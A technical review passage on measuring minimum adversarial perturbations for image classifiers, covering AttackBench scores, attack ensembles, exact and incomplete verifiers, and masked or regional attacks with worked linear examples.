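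An attack with no limit on the perturbation's size should succeed on every input, because any image from another class counts as an adversarial example. Checking for this catches some broken attacks. In AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, one library's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38 to 43 percent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm.

### AttackBench: attacks at equal cost

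Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the models, settings and amount of computation for comparing it with older ones. AttackBench, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It counts the passes itself, stops an attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found. For attacks that need a maximum perturbation size set in advance, it searches for the smallest size that works.

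Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They kept the default settings except where the limit required changes. They ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models with the full test set of 10,000 images, and 35 of them on four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. The paper reports 815 experiments, but these runs add up to 650.

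To score an attack, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image and draws the robustness-perturbation curve from these distances. Let $A^*$ be the area under that curve, $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which it reaches zero, and $\alpha$ the model's ordinary accuracy. If $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, Cinà and colleagues define its optimality as

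$$\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\alpha\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100 percent, and one that finds no adversarial perturbation up to $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The final score is the average over models.

The score does not measure percentage error in the distance, and a single very robust image can raise it even when the attack makes large relative errors on the others. Suppose the best distances for four correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and an attack doubles the first three but finds the fourth exactly. With distances capped at $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the areas are 0.55 for the best curve and 0.8 for the attack, so the attack scores $0.2/0.45$, or 44 percent. If the fourth distance is instead 10, the attack again finds it exactly, and $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, the areas become 2.8 and 3.1. The score rises to $6.9/7.2$,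 or 96 percent, although three of the four distances are still twice as large as they should be.

"Optimal" also means only the best result in the pool of 102 implementations. If they all miss the same smaller perturbation, the best curve is too high and the scores do not show the error.

| Norm | Highest score on CIFAR-10 | Highest score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
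| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) adjusts the penalty weight during the search. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The lead is clearest in l0, where FMN comes second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3 percent. In the other norms, several attacks are within a few points of the top. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-scoring ones separate the step's length from the gradient's length. The benchmark did not test either feature in isolation, though both seem sensible.

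DeepFool is now among the weakest attacks in l2. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 tests, it scores 40.6 percent in one library and 32.3 percent in another, close to the 37.9 percent of the single-step fast gradient method, which it clearly beat in 2015. The conditions differ from those in 2015, though, because four of the five CIFAR-10 models have defences and AttackBench searches for the best step length for each image, which helps the single-step method. DeepFool also stops early, after about 500 of its 2,000 passes in the higher-scoring version.

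Scores can differ more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. In l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scores 90.9 percent with its original code and 26 percent with the ART library. By default, ART uses five random starts instead of one, which uses up the passes before the search reaches small budgets. The extra starts would help if computation were unlimited. In l-infinity on ImageNet, APGD scores 97.0 percent in one library and 39.1 percent with its original code. A plausible cause is the loss, which is a ratio of logit gaps in the library and cross-entropy in the original code.

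Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three crashes:

- The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified starting point.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks can fail on a batch because of an indexing error.
- The l0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during its projection step.

They also found versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack that compute two backward passes per gradient step when one is enough, so these versions take half as many steps for the same number of backward passes.

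### Ensembles of attacks

No attack in AttackBench scores 100 percent, so different attacks must be best on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore build ensembles, which run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, some of which work in only one or two norms. All seven can target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and five can run from five random starts.

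A greedy procedure allocates queries (forward and backward passes) among the attacks. Starting from zero, it repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises average optimality most per query. For l0, it divides 4,000 queries into 800 for a basic run of σ-zero, 2,400 for σ-zero restarts, 600 for PDPGD, and 200 for FMN. Scionis and colleagues used the procedure to select the ensembles on 17 defended models, then tested them on 13 others.

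Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of APGD with FAB and a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack works at one perturbation size and doesn't return minimum distances, so they ran it at ten sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Its scores are therefore approximate. The table gives mean optimality on the 13 held-out models.

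| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | no l0 version | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

With 12,000 queries, the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on all 13 models in l1, on 12 in l2 and on 10 in l-infinity. The l2 ensemble needs only 4,000 queries to do so on 12 models.

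The ensembles' advantage shrinks at the perturbation sizes that public leaderboards use. The 12,000-query ensemble finds at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 models in l2, on 10 in l1 and on only 5 in l-infinity. The largest difference is in l2 on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack leaves a robust accuracy of 20.3 percent and the ensemble 15.5 percent. In l-infinity, AutoAttack is ahead by 0.2 points on average and needed at most 6,691 queries per model. AutoAttack therefore remains the more efficient choice for a single l-infinity budget, while the ensembles are better for estimating distances, especially in l2.

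In l0, scores on individual held-out models range from 98.1 to 99.8 percent at 12,000 queries. The lowest is for a model trained against l0 perturbations, and that model's score is only 92.5 percent at 4,000 queries. A small query budget would therefore have overstated the robustness of the kind of model that an l0 evaluation is meant to test.

These percentages again compare attacks with the best of their own pool, which contains only three attacks for l0. The comparison also favours the ensembles over AutoAttack, because only the ensembles are subsets of the pool that defines the optimum. Gradient masking could mislead every attack in the pool at once, so Scionis and colleagues suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

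### Exact distances on small networks

Measuring how far an attack's perturbation exceeds the true minimum requires a verifier. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the decision or returns one that does. Bisection on that size then gives the minimum distance to any chosen precision.

Carlini and colleagues looked for the smallest adversarial perturbations for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels for ten images, which gave 90 problems. For each problem, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a first perturbation, and a verifier called Reluplex then located the minimum distance to within 0.001.

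| Training | Norm | Problems solved | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the ordinary network in l1, the verifier solved only 6 of the 90 problems, too few for a useful average. The solved problems may also be unrepresentative. In l-infinity, the attack's mean distance on the ordinary network was 0.042 for the solved problems but 0.063 for all 90.

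Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the exact distance was 30 or 40 percent below the attack's, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21 to 47 percent below, depending on the target label. Gradient descent had started in a direction away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution fixed this, but random initial steps did not help much. An attack that did badly on an image for one target label often did badly on the same image for others. Averaging over many images can therefore reduce the effect of such errors, but trying more target labels for the same image may not.

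The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' mean distances more accurately than it estimated either distance. On the 35 l-infinity problems that the verifier solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's figures, 0.042 and 0.18, give a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both distances by similar proportions, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. They may not cancel in other comparisons, because an attack may be much weaker on one network than on the other.

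Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, extended exact verification to much larger networks. They write each ReLU as a set of linear constraints with one on-off variable. If a unit's input $x$ must lie between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq 0,\quad y \geq x,\quad y \leq u\,a,\quad y \leq x - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

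Setting $a = 0$ forces $y$ to be 0, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y$ to equal $x$. Within the permitted region, the unit is always off if $u$ is negative and always on if $l$ is positive, so neither case needs an on-off variable. A solver then searches the remaining combinations of on-off values.

The comparison with PGD shows how many adversarial examples a fixed-budget attack misses. The MNIST rows describe networks of the same design, each trained to be robust to perturbations of the size shown.

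| Images | ReLU units | l-infinity size | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

At a perturbation size of 0.4, PGD overstates robust accuracy by almost 10 points, but its estimates of the minimum distance could still be close. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is far more likely to miss a perturbation when the minimum distance is close to the permitted size, so it might have succeeded on many of the images it missed if slightly larger perturbations had been allowed.

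Whether verification succeeds depends less on a network's total number of units than on how many of them can be either on or off within the permitted region. Verifying one MNIST network with 500 units took an average of 312 seconds per image and still left its robust accuracy anywhere between 69 and 86 percent. Verifying another with 48,064 units took 46 seconds and left almost no uncertainty. On average, 298 units could be either on or off in the small network and 312 in the large one, which had been trained with a method that makes proofs easier.

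### Lower bounds that are faster but looser

Incomplete verifiers save time by replacing the network with a simpler approximation that covers every output the real network could produce. If the approximation never changes the decision, the real network cannot either. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may or may not change its decision.

The resulting lower bounds can be far below the true minimum. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best l-infinity bound from such methods was less than half the exact minimum distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared lower bounds with the distances PGD found on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the bounds on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times the bounds on CIFAR-10.

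Carlini and colleagues measured an average attack error of about 12 percent. Together with this result, that suggests the gap between the bounds comes mostly from weak proofs and less from weak attacks, though the figures can't simply be combined because the networks are different. When the bounds differ by a factor of 5, the attack's error may be smaller than that.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound how much a simple attack's perturbation can exceed the true minimum when the input is near the decision boundary. The attack computes the gradient once, at the input, and moves in a straight line along it until the decision changes. If the boundary is smooth, the gradient at a nearby input points almost straight at the closest boundary point, so the perturbation is only slightly larger than the minimum.

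In the curved example from the discussion of DeepFool, the straight line from $(0, 0.5)$ meets the boundary at a distance of 0.931, 8.5 percent above the true minimum of 0.858. When the same method starts halfway along the shortest path to the boundary, it gives a distance of 0.433, 0.9 percent above the true minimum of 0.429.

Brau and colleagues prove that such a bound on the error holds within a distance of the boundary that depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives. Within that region, dividing the distance the attack finds by the largest possible error factor gives a lower bound on the true distance. But they estimate the region's size from experiments, so the guarantee for a particular network depends on that estimate being accurate. They also ran strong attacks, which found no perturbation smaller than their lower bounds. This supports the bounds but is weaker than a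 verifier's proof, which would not depend on attacks failing.

### Proofs for sparse perturbations

Exact verification in l0 has to cover every choice of pixels to change, and a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, describe a verifier that checks these sets in groups. Each group contains all the choices that place at least a given number of the changed pixels inside a particular set. The verifier bounds the combined effect of the most influential pixels that the group allows. If the bound is too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the group into smaller ones, and it passes the hardest cases to a solver of the kind that Tjeng and colleagues used.

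The experiment by Deng and colleagues also tests the σ-zero attack. They first ran it on greyscale images of digits and clothing, and excluded every image for which it found an adversarial example within the pixel budget. The verifier then had up to 30 minutes for each remaining image. If it proved that no adversarial example exists within the budget, σ-zero had not missed one. The table gives the combined results for 11 networks with between 384 and 4,504 neurons, counting an image once for each network.

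| Pixels that may change | Cases where σ-zero found nothing | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

These counts also show that σ-zero often finds the exact minimum. When the budget rises from 3 to 4 pixels, 91 cases drop out because σ-zero found a four-pixel perturbation for each. The verifier had already proved all 91 robust to three-pixel changes, so their minimum is exactly 4. Another 109 cases drop out at 5 pixels for the same reason. At most 10 of those lack a proof of robustness to four-pixel changes, so at least 99 have a minimum of exactly 5.

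The unproved cases at 5 and 6 pixels could be robust images that the verifier ran out of time to prove robust, or images with adversarial perturbations that σ-zero missed. Better verifiers are leaving fewer unproved cases. At 5 pixels, the strongest earlier tool, also from 2026, proved 375 of the 740 cases.

On its largest network, a digit classifier with 34,688 neurons, the verifier FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 candidate images robust to three-pixel changes, taking 13 minutes on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it proved 4 of 5. Tjeng and colleagues verified a larger CIFAR-10 network, with 107,496 units, in l-infinity, but it classifies only 27 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the comparison covers a single perturbation size. Direct measurements of the gap between an attack's distance and the exact minimum in l1 and l-infinity come from the much smaller network of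 Carlini and colleagues. Neither AttackBench nor Scionis and colleagues give lower bounds for the ImageNet models they attack, so their scores don't show how far the best known perturbations are from the true minimum.

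## How is an attack confined to part of the input?

The attacks described above may change every feature. A masked attack may change only some of them, such as the pixels of the background. Its mask $m$ contains a 1 for each feature that may change and a 0 for each that must stay as it is. The masked minimum distance comes from the same minimisation as before, with one more condition:

$$\rho_m(x) = \min_d \|d\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+d) \neq F(x), \quad x+d \ \text{is valid}, \quad d_i = 0 \ \text{wherever} \ m_i = 0.$$

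Luo (2022), in *ExploreADV*, a master's thesis, defines this quantity in l-infinity and calls it the robust radius of a region.

For a linear classifier whose features may take any value, the dual-norm rule still gives the exact answer if the denominator includes only the permitted weights:

$$\rho_m(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|m \odot w\|_q}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the running example, with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a score of 5, the unmasked l2 distance is 1. A mask that permits changes to only the first feature gives 5/4, or 1.25, and a mask that permits changes to only the other three gives 5/3, or 1.67. In l-infinity, the order reverses, with a distance of 1.25 for the first mask and 1 for the second. Adding features to a mask can lower the distance but never raise it.

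Three procedures go by names such as "masked", "regional" or "localized" attack. The first computes a perturbation of the whole input, then erases part of it. The second applies the mask at every step, so the attack optimises inside the region. The third limits each pixel's change separately.

### Erasing part of a finished perturbation

Erasing part of a perturbation doesn't measure the masked minimum distance. The smallest l2 perturbation in the linear example lowers the four features by 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Keeping only the first change lowers the score by 3.2, which isn't enough to change the decision. The first feature can change the decision alone, but it must be lowered by 1.25, because 0.8 is enough only in combination with the other three changes.

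Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used erasure on ImageNet, computing perturbations for whole images and then keeping only the part inside a box around the object or only the part outside it. The object part lowered accuracy about as much as the full perturbation, and the background part lowered it much less. Luo and colleagues point out that the attacks may find perturbations on the object more easily, and that effective background perturbations could also exist. Their next experiment measured how linearly the network responds to a perturbation, which doesn't show whether they do. Optimising an attack within the background would test this directly.

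They also tried the perturbations at different sizes. In the linear example, enlarging the remaining change from 0.8 to 1.25 gives the right answer, but enlarging can fail in other cases because it never changes a perturbation's direction. Suppose a decision changes if two features both rise by at least 1, or if the first falls by at least 2. The smallest unmasked perturbation raises both features by 1 and has length 1.41. Erasing the second feature's change leaves only a rise in the first, and no enlargement of that rise changes the decision. An attack confined to the first feature can change the decision by lowering that feature by 2.

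Erasure is more useful for choosing a mask. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, start with a perturbation of the whole image and erase parts of it with up to 1,000 random masks. They score each pixel by the average loss over the masks that keep it, retain the highest-scoring pixels, and run PGD again on those alone. They expect the scores to be most accurate when the attack's success depends on pixels that matter individually rather than in groups, and when they remove few pixels at a time. They therefore remove pixels in up to 11 rounds and optimise the perturbation again before each one.

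### Applying the mask at every step

In l-infinity, masked PGD repeats the update

$$d_{t+1} = m \odot \mathrm{clip}\big(d_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x+d_t)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

and keeps the pixels in their valid range. *XSPA* (2026), an attack whose mask is a thin X across the image, follows the same order of sign step, clipping and masking. The attack computes each gradient at the partly perturbed image, so the permitted features can make up for the frozen ones. In the linear example, the first feature keeps falling until it passes 1.25, if the budget allows.

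A paper's wording may not make clear which procedure it uses. The attack in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) optimises inside the region, because its update rule masks each sign step before adding it to the image and takes the next gradient at the result. However, the paper describes the method as multiplying "the original perturbations" by a mask, which suggests erasure.

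In l-infinity, the mask can come before or after the sign and the clipping, because both operations treat each feature separately. In l2, the mask must come before the scaling. Suppose only the fourth feature may change and the attack takes steps of length 1. Scaling the full gradient (4, 2, 2, 1) to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and masking then leaves a step of length 0.2. In l1, the steepest step changes only the feature with the largest slope, so masking afterwards can leave no step. An attack with a random start must mask the starting perturbation too.

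Masked DeepFool replaces the gradient of the score gap with its masked version:

$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{g_k}{\|m \odot \nabla g_k\|_2^2}\; m \odot \nabla g_k.$$

If only the first feature may change, this gives $\frac{5}{16} \times 4 = 1.25$, which is the exact answer in one step. The attack should also use the masked gradient to choose the nearest class, since a class that is close when the whole image may change can be far away when only the background may change.

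For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Sooksatra and Rivas (2022), in *Evaluation of adversarial attacks sensitivity of classifiers with occluded input data*, put the mask into the definition of the perturbation:

$$d = m \odot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1) - x\right).$$

The attack then minimises the size of $d$ plus the usual penalty for an unchanged decision. The perturbation is zero at every frozen pixel, whatever the value of $v$ there. Sooksatra and Rivas also adapt JSMA, the greedy l0 attack, by restricting it to permitted features. They were motivated by malware detection, where an attacker can change only the parts of a program that can be altered without breaking it, but they ran their tests on images.

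### Capping each pixel separately

ExploreADV gives each pixel its own cap $\varepsilon_i$ between 0 and 1, and requires $|d_i| \leq \varepsilon_i$. A cap of 0 freezes the pixel, and a cap of 1 leaves it free within the valid range, so a mask is a set of caps that are all 0 or 1. Caps between 0 and 1 pose a different problem, because they limit how much a pixel can change without freezing it. In the linear example, a cap of 0.5 on the first feature raised the l2 distance from 1 to 1.12.

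ExploreADV first uses DeepFool to search for any perturbation within the caps that changes the decision. If DeepFool fails, ExploreADV returns nothing. Otherwise, it uses the Brendel-Bethge attack to reduce the perturbation's l-infinity size under the same caps.

Luo first compared ExploreADV with DeepFool, FAB, Brendel-Bethge and FMN on seven networks, using 100 correctly classified images for each network and letting the attacks change any part of the image. ExploreADV found the smallest average perturbation on six of the seven, but always by less than 4 percent over the next-best attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 3.0 for FMN and 19.2 for Brendel-Bethge.

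Another test confined the attack to a window of 10 by 10 pixels and moved the window to every position in the image. The table compares the average l-infinity size of the perturbation for the whole image with the average for each image's most vulnerable window. STL-10 contains photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and its window figure comes from only 10 images.

| Images | Network | Whole image | Most vulnerable window |
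|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.062 | 0.206 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.153 | 0.261 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 0.0082 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, defended | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual, defended | 0.034 | 0.105 |
| STL-10 | Convolutional | 0.0044 | 0.111 |

The window figures are less certain than the others, because the thesis does not compare them with another attack's and ExploreADV's first stage is inefficient for small masks. That stage computes DeepFool's step for the whole image, then clips it to the caps. In the linear example, the l-infinity step lowers every feature by 5/9. If only the first feature may change, the score falls by 2.2 instead of 5, and each later round removes four ninths of what is left. Bringing the score below 2 percent of its original value takes 7 rounds, or 34 if only the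 fourth feature may change. ExploreADV allows 50 rounds, which would remove only 42 percent of the score for a linear classifier with equal weights and a 10 by 10 window in a 96 by 96 image.

Masking the gradient before computing the step would fix this, as would solving for the step exactly under the limits on each feature. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives fast algorithms for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a linearised classifier's decision when every feature must stay within limits. The projection that Croce and Hein use in FAB accepts separate limits for each feature, so setting both limits to a feature's current value would keep that feature fixed.

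Caps can also make a perturbation harder to see. ExploreADV can set each cap to the local variation in brightness or colour, which allows little change in smooth areas. With these caps, it succeeded on only 24 and 14 percent of images for the two MNIST networks. Multiplying all caps by 1.2 after every ten rounds raised the rates to 60 and 52 percent. A cap of zero stays zero when multiplied, so the attack still cannot change the evenly black background of a digit. The resulting perturbation sizes are also hard to compare between images, because the caps may have grown by different amounts.

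### When no perturbation inside the mask works

There may be no perturbation inside a mask, however large, that changes the decision. For example, if only the first feature can change, and by at most 1, the score of 5 cannot fall below 1. The decision therefore stays the same, and the masked minimum distance is infinite.

For a linear classifier, one can check whether any permitted perturbation changes the decision by moving every permitted feature to whichever limit lowers the score most. FAB runs the same check on its linear approximation of the classifier. If no valid point lies on the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the valid point closest to that boundary and continues from there. For a deep network, only a verifier can prove that no such perturbation exists.

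The record should therefore distinguish between a measured distance, a failed search and a proof that no adversarial perturbation exists in the region. ExploreADV records every failure as a distance of 1.0. No valid l-infinity perturbation is larger than that, but some of these regions may have no adversarial perturbation, and so no finite distance. In l2, the corresponding maximum would depend on the size of the region. It is $\sqrt{300}$, or 17.3, for a 10 by 10 colour window and 388 for a whole 224 by 224 colour image, so a failure in the smaller region would be recorded as a smaller distance.

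Leaving out failed attacks lowers the average perturbation size, as it does without a mask, so the harder of two regions can appear easier to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues average only the masked examples that still fool a second network, so each average comes from a different set of images. Sooksatra and Rivas avoid this problem when they compare regions for a whole class of images, because they compare success rates first and average sizes only if the rates are equal.

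A robustness-perturbation curve can include failed attacks without assigning them a distance. Images where the attack failed count as robust at every perturbation size tried, so the curve levels off above zero.

Attacks fail more often as the mask shrinks. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked one ImageNet network on 50 images, using central masks of four sizes. PGD's success rate fell from 100 percent on the whole image to 36 percent with the smallest mask, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's rate fell from 82 to 72 percent. Reddy and Gujral describe the smallest mask as a quarter of the pixels, but it was probably a quarter of the image's width and height, or about 6 percent of the pixels. Their single-step attack changes each permitted pixel by the same amount, and its average change over the whole image fell by 94 percent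 with this mask.

### Where masks come from

The simplest masks are fixed shapes. Sooksatra and Rivas use the top and bottom halves of an image. Ozbulak and colleagues use central squares, frames around the edge and randomly chosen pixels, each covering about 17, 28 or 45 percent of the image. Matching the areas matters because a larger mask gives the attack more features to change. Other masks depend on what the attacker can physically alter. One attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) keeps only the gradient inside a mask shaped like eyeglass frames.

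A bounding box or a segmentation can separate an object from its background. The box is easy to draw but usually includes some background, while the segmentation follows the object's outline more closely. *When Background Matters* (2026) uses MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, to find the area relevant to a diagnosis, then perturbs only the largest square patches outside it. If the segmentation misses part of that area, the background mask may include the missed part. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) takes the foreground from the attacked model's own output and enlarges it slightly to cover the edges. This needs no human labels, but the mask depends on what the model treats as foreground.

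Other masks come from saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the output. *Fooling Object Detectors* (2021) averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image and keeps the pixels where the average exceeds a threshold. ExploreADV adds up a saliency map inside each window and attacks the window with the highest total. On one CIFAR-10 network, this took 34 seconds per image, while trying every window took more than 5,000. The chosen window needed a perturbation 1.46 times as large as the best window did, and this ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.0 across the seven networks. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) instead optimises noise over a whole sign and applies a threshold to find the mask. All these methods are designed to find pixels that are easy to attack, so a small distance inside such a mask partly results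 from how the researchers chose the mask.

A mask can't express rules that link several features, such as a limit on the ratio of debt to income in a loan application. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest l2 perturbation that satisfies a given set of differentiable constraints. Freezing a feature is a simple case of such a constraint. The search penalises violations but doesn't rule them out, so they count an attack as successful only if the final input satisfies every constraint.

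### Masks that replace or hide pixels

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces a region's contents instead of adding a small change. *CertMask* (2025) writes the result as $m \odot z + (1-m) \odot x$, where $z$ is the content the attacker chooses. If $z$ can take any valid value, this produces the same images as a masked perturbation with no size limit. A patch at a given place can therefore change the decision exactly when the masked minimum distance there is finite.

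Hiding a region, for example by painting it grey, tests only one replacement for its content. If the decision changes, the distance between the original and altered inputs is an upper bound on the masked minimum distance. If it doesn't, other content in the region might still change the decision.

Defences also use masks, but these hide pixels, so the classifier loses information. An attack mask leaves the whole image visible and limits only what the attacker may change. The defence *CertMask* covers parts of the image to remove a possible patch. *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022) trains classifiers on images with randomly hidden grid cells. Accuracy on unattacked images was 85 percent when each cell had a one-in-three chance of being hidden, and 76 percent when the chance was four in five.

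## What follows when masked and unmasked attacks give different sizes?

The true masked minimum distance is never smaller than the unmasked one. Every perturbation available to a masked attack is also available to an unmasked attack, so the smallest successful unmasked perturbation is no larger than the smallest masked one. This holds for every classifier, norm and mask, as long as both distances use the same input and the same test of success. It also applies to two masks when one contains the other.

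Distances found by attacks can break this rule. Suppose an unmasked attack returns a perturbation of size 3 and a masked attack returns one of size 2 for the same image. The masked perturbation is also a perturbation of the whole image, so the unmasked minimum is at most 2, and the unmasked attack overestimated it by at least 50%. An evaluator should replace the 3 with 2 and restart the unmasked attack from the masked perturbation. Changing the other features as well may make the perturbation smaller.

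A larger size from the masked attack is harder to interpret. If the unmasked attack finds a perturbation of size 2 and the masked attack finds one of size 3, the mask may have made the decision harder to change, or the masked attack may have missed a smaller perturbation. A proof that the smallest masked perturbation is larger than 2 would confirm the first explanation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use similar reasoning to detect gradient masking. An attacker who knows the network can do everything an attacker without this knowledge can, so if the attack without gradients works better, the gradient attack must be failing. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) defines the fooling rate of a set of directions, for a fixed budget, as the highest rate any attacker could achieve within them. By definition,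 then, it can't exceed the rate for the whole space.

If a masked attack finds a smaller perturbation than an unmasked one, this shows that the unmasked attack is weak, but only when size is measured in the norm that both attacks minimise. In the running linear example, with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a score of 5, the smallest l2 perturbation has an l1 size of 1.8. If only the first feature may change, the l1 size falls to 1.25, even though each perturbation is the smallest possible in l2 for the features allowed to change.

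A restricted search can find a smaller perturbation than an unrestricted one because it has fewer directions to explore. *Guessing Smart* (2018) uses this idea to speed up the Boundary Attack by making larger random moves at pixels where the adversarial image still differs a lot from the original, and smaller ones elsewhere. With a limited number of queries, a mask that excludes unhelpful pixels could have a similar effect.

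### A study in which masks seemed to make attacks easier

Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that confining an attack to part of an image can considerably reduce the size of the perturbation. For one ImageNet image, their attack found an l2 perturbation of 6.63 when it could change every pixel, but 2.37 when it could change only a central square covering 16 percent of the image. Central squares covering 28 and 44 percent gave 2.49 and 6.52. Any perturbation allowed in a smaller square is also allowed in a larger one, so the minimum size cannot rise as the square grows, yet the reported sizes rise at every step. The minimum for the whole image is therefore at most 2.37, and the unmasked attack returned a perturbation at least 2.8 times as large as necessary.

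At each step, their attack moved every permitted pixel value by 0.004, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. It did not minimise any norm, and only the valid pixel range limited the total change. A single step on a whole 224 by 224 colour image has an l2 size of about 1.55, compared with 0.62 inside the smallest square. The minimum distance is often smaller than either. For CaffeNet, a close relative of the AlexNet network used for this image, DeepFool's average ratio of 0.0027 corresponds to an l2 size of roughly 0.5, given the average image norm in Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*.

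Sign steps can make a masked attack look easier even on a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier gives an input with 100 features a score of 22. The 16 central features have weight 5, and the other 84 have weight 1.

| Features that may change | True l2 distance | l2 size with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 | 1.34 |
| The 16 in the centre | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The mask raises the true distance by 10 percent but lowers the distance the attack finds by 18 percent. Without the mask, the attack moves the 84 outer features as far as the central ones, although the outer features contribute much less to the drop in score.

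This effect is too small to explain the whole drop in the example image. On a linear classifier, confining sign steps to a share $s$ of the features can shrink their l2 size to no less than $\sqrt{s}$ times the original. For a share of 16 percent, the limit is 0.4, and only a classifier that ignores almost everything outside the centre would reach it. The observed factor was 0.36, so overshooting or a poor search path probably also contributed.

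Requiring each example to fool a second network too is another source of error. The ordering rule still applies, because masked and unmasked examples had to meet the same requirement. But the attack had no gradients from the second network, so it could not search directly for the smallest perturbation that fools both.

The table gives their average l2 sizes for masks that each cover about 17 percent of the pixels.

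| Attacked network, second network | Whole image | Centre | Random pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG-16 | 7.35 | 6.55 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
| AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 6.39 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
| VGG-16, AlexNet | 6.91 | 4.01 | 5.20 | 6.07 |
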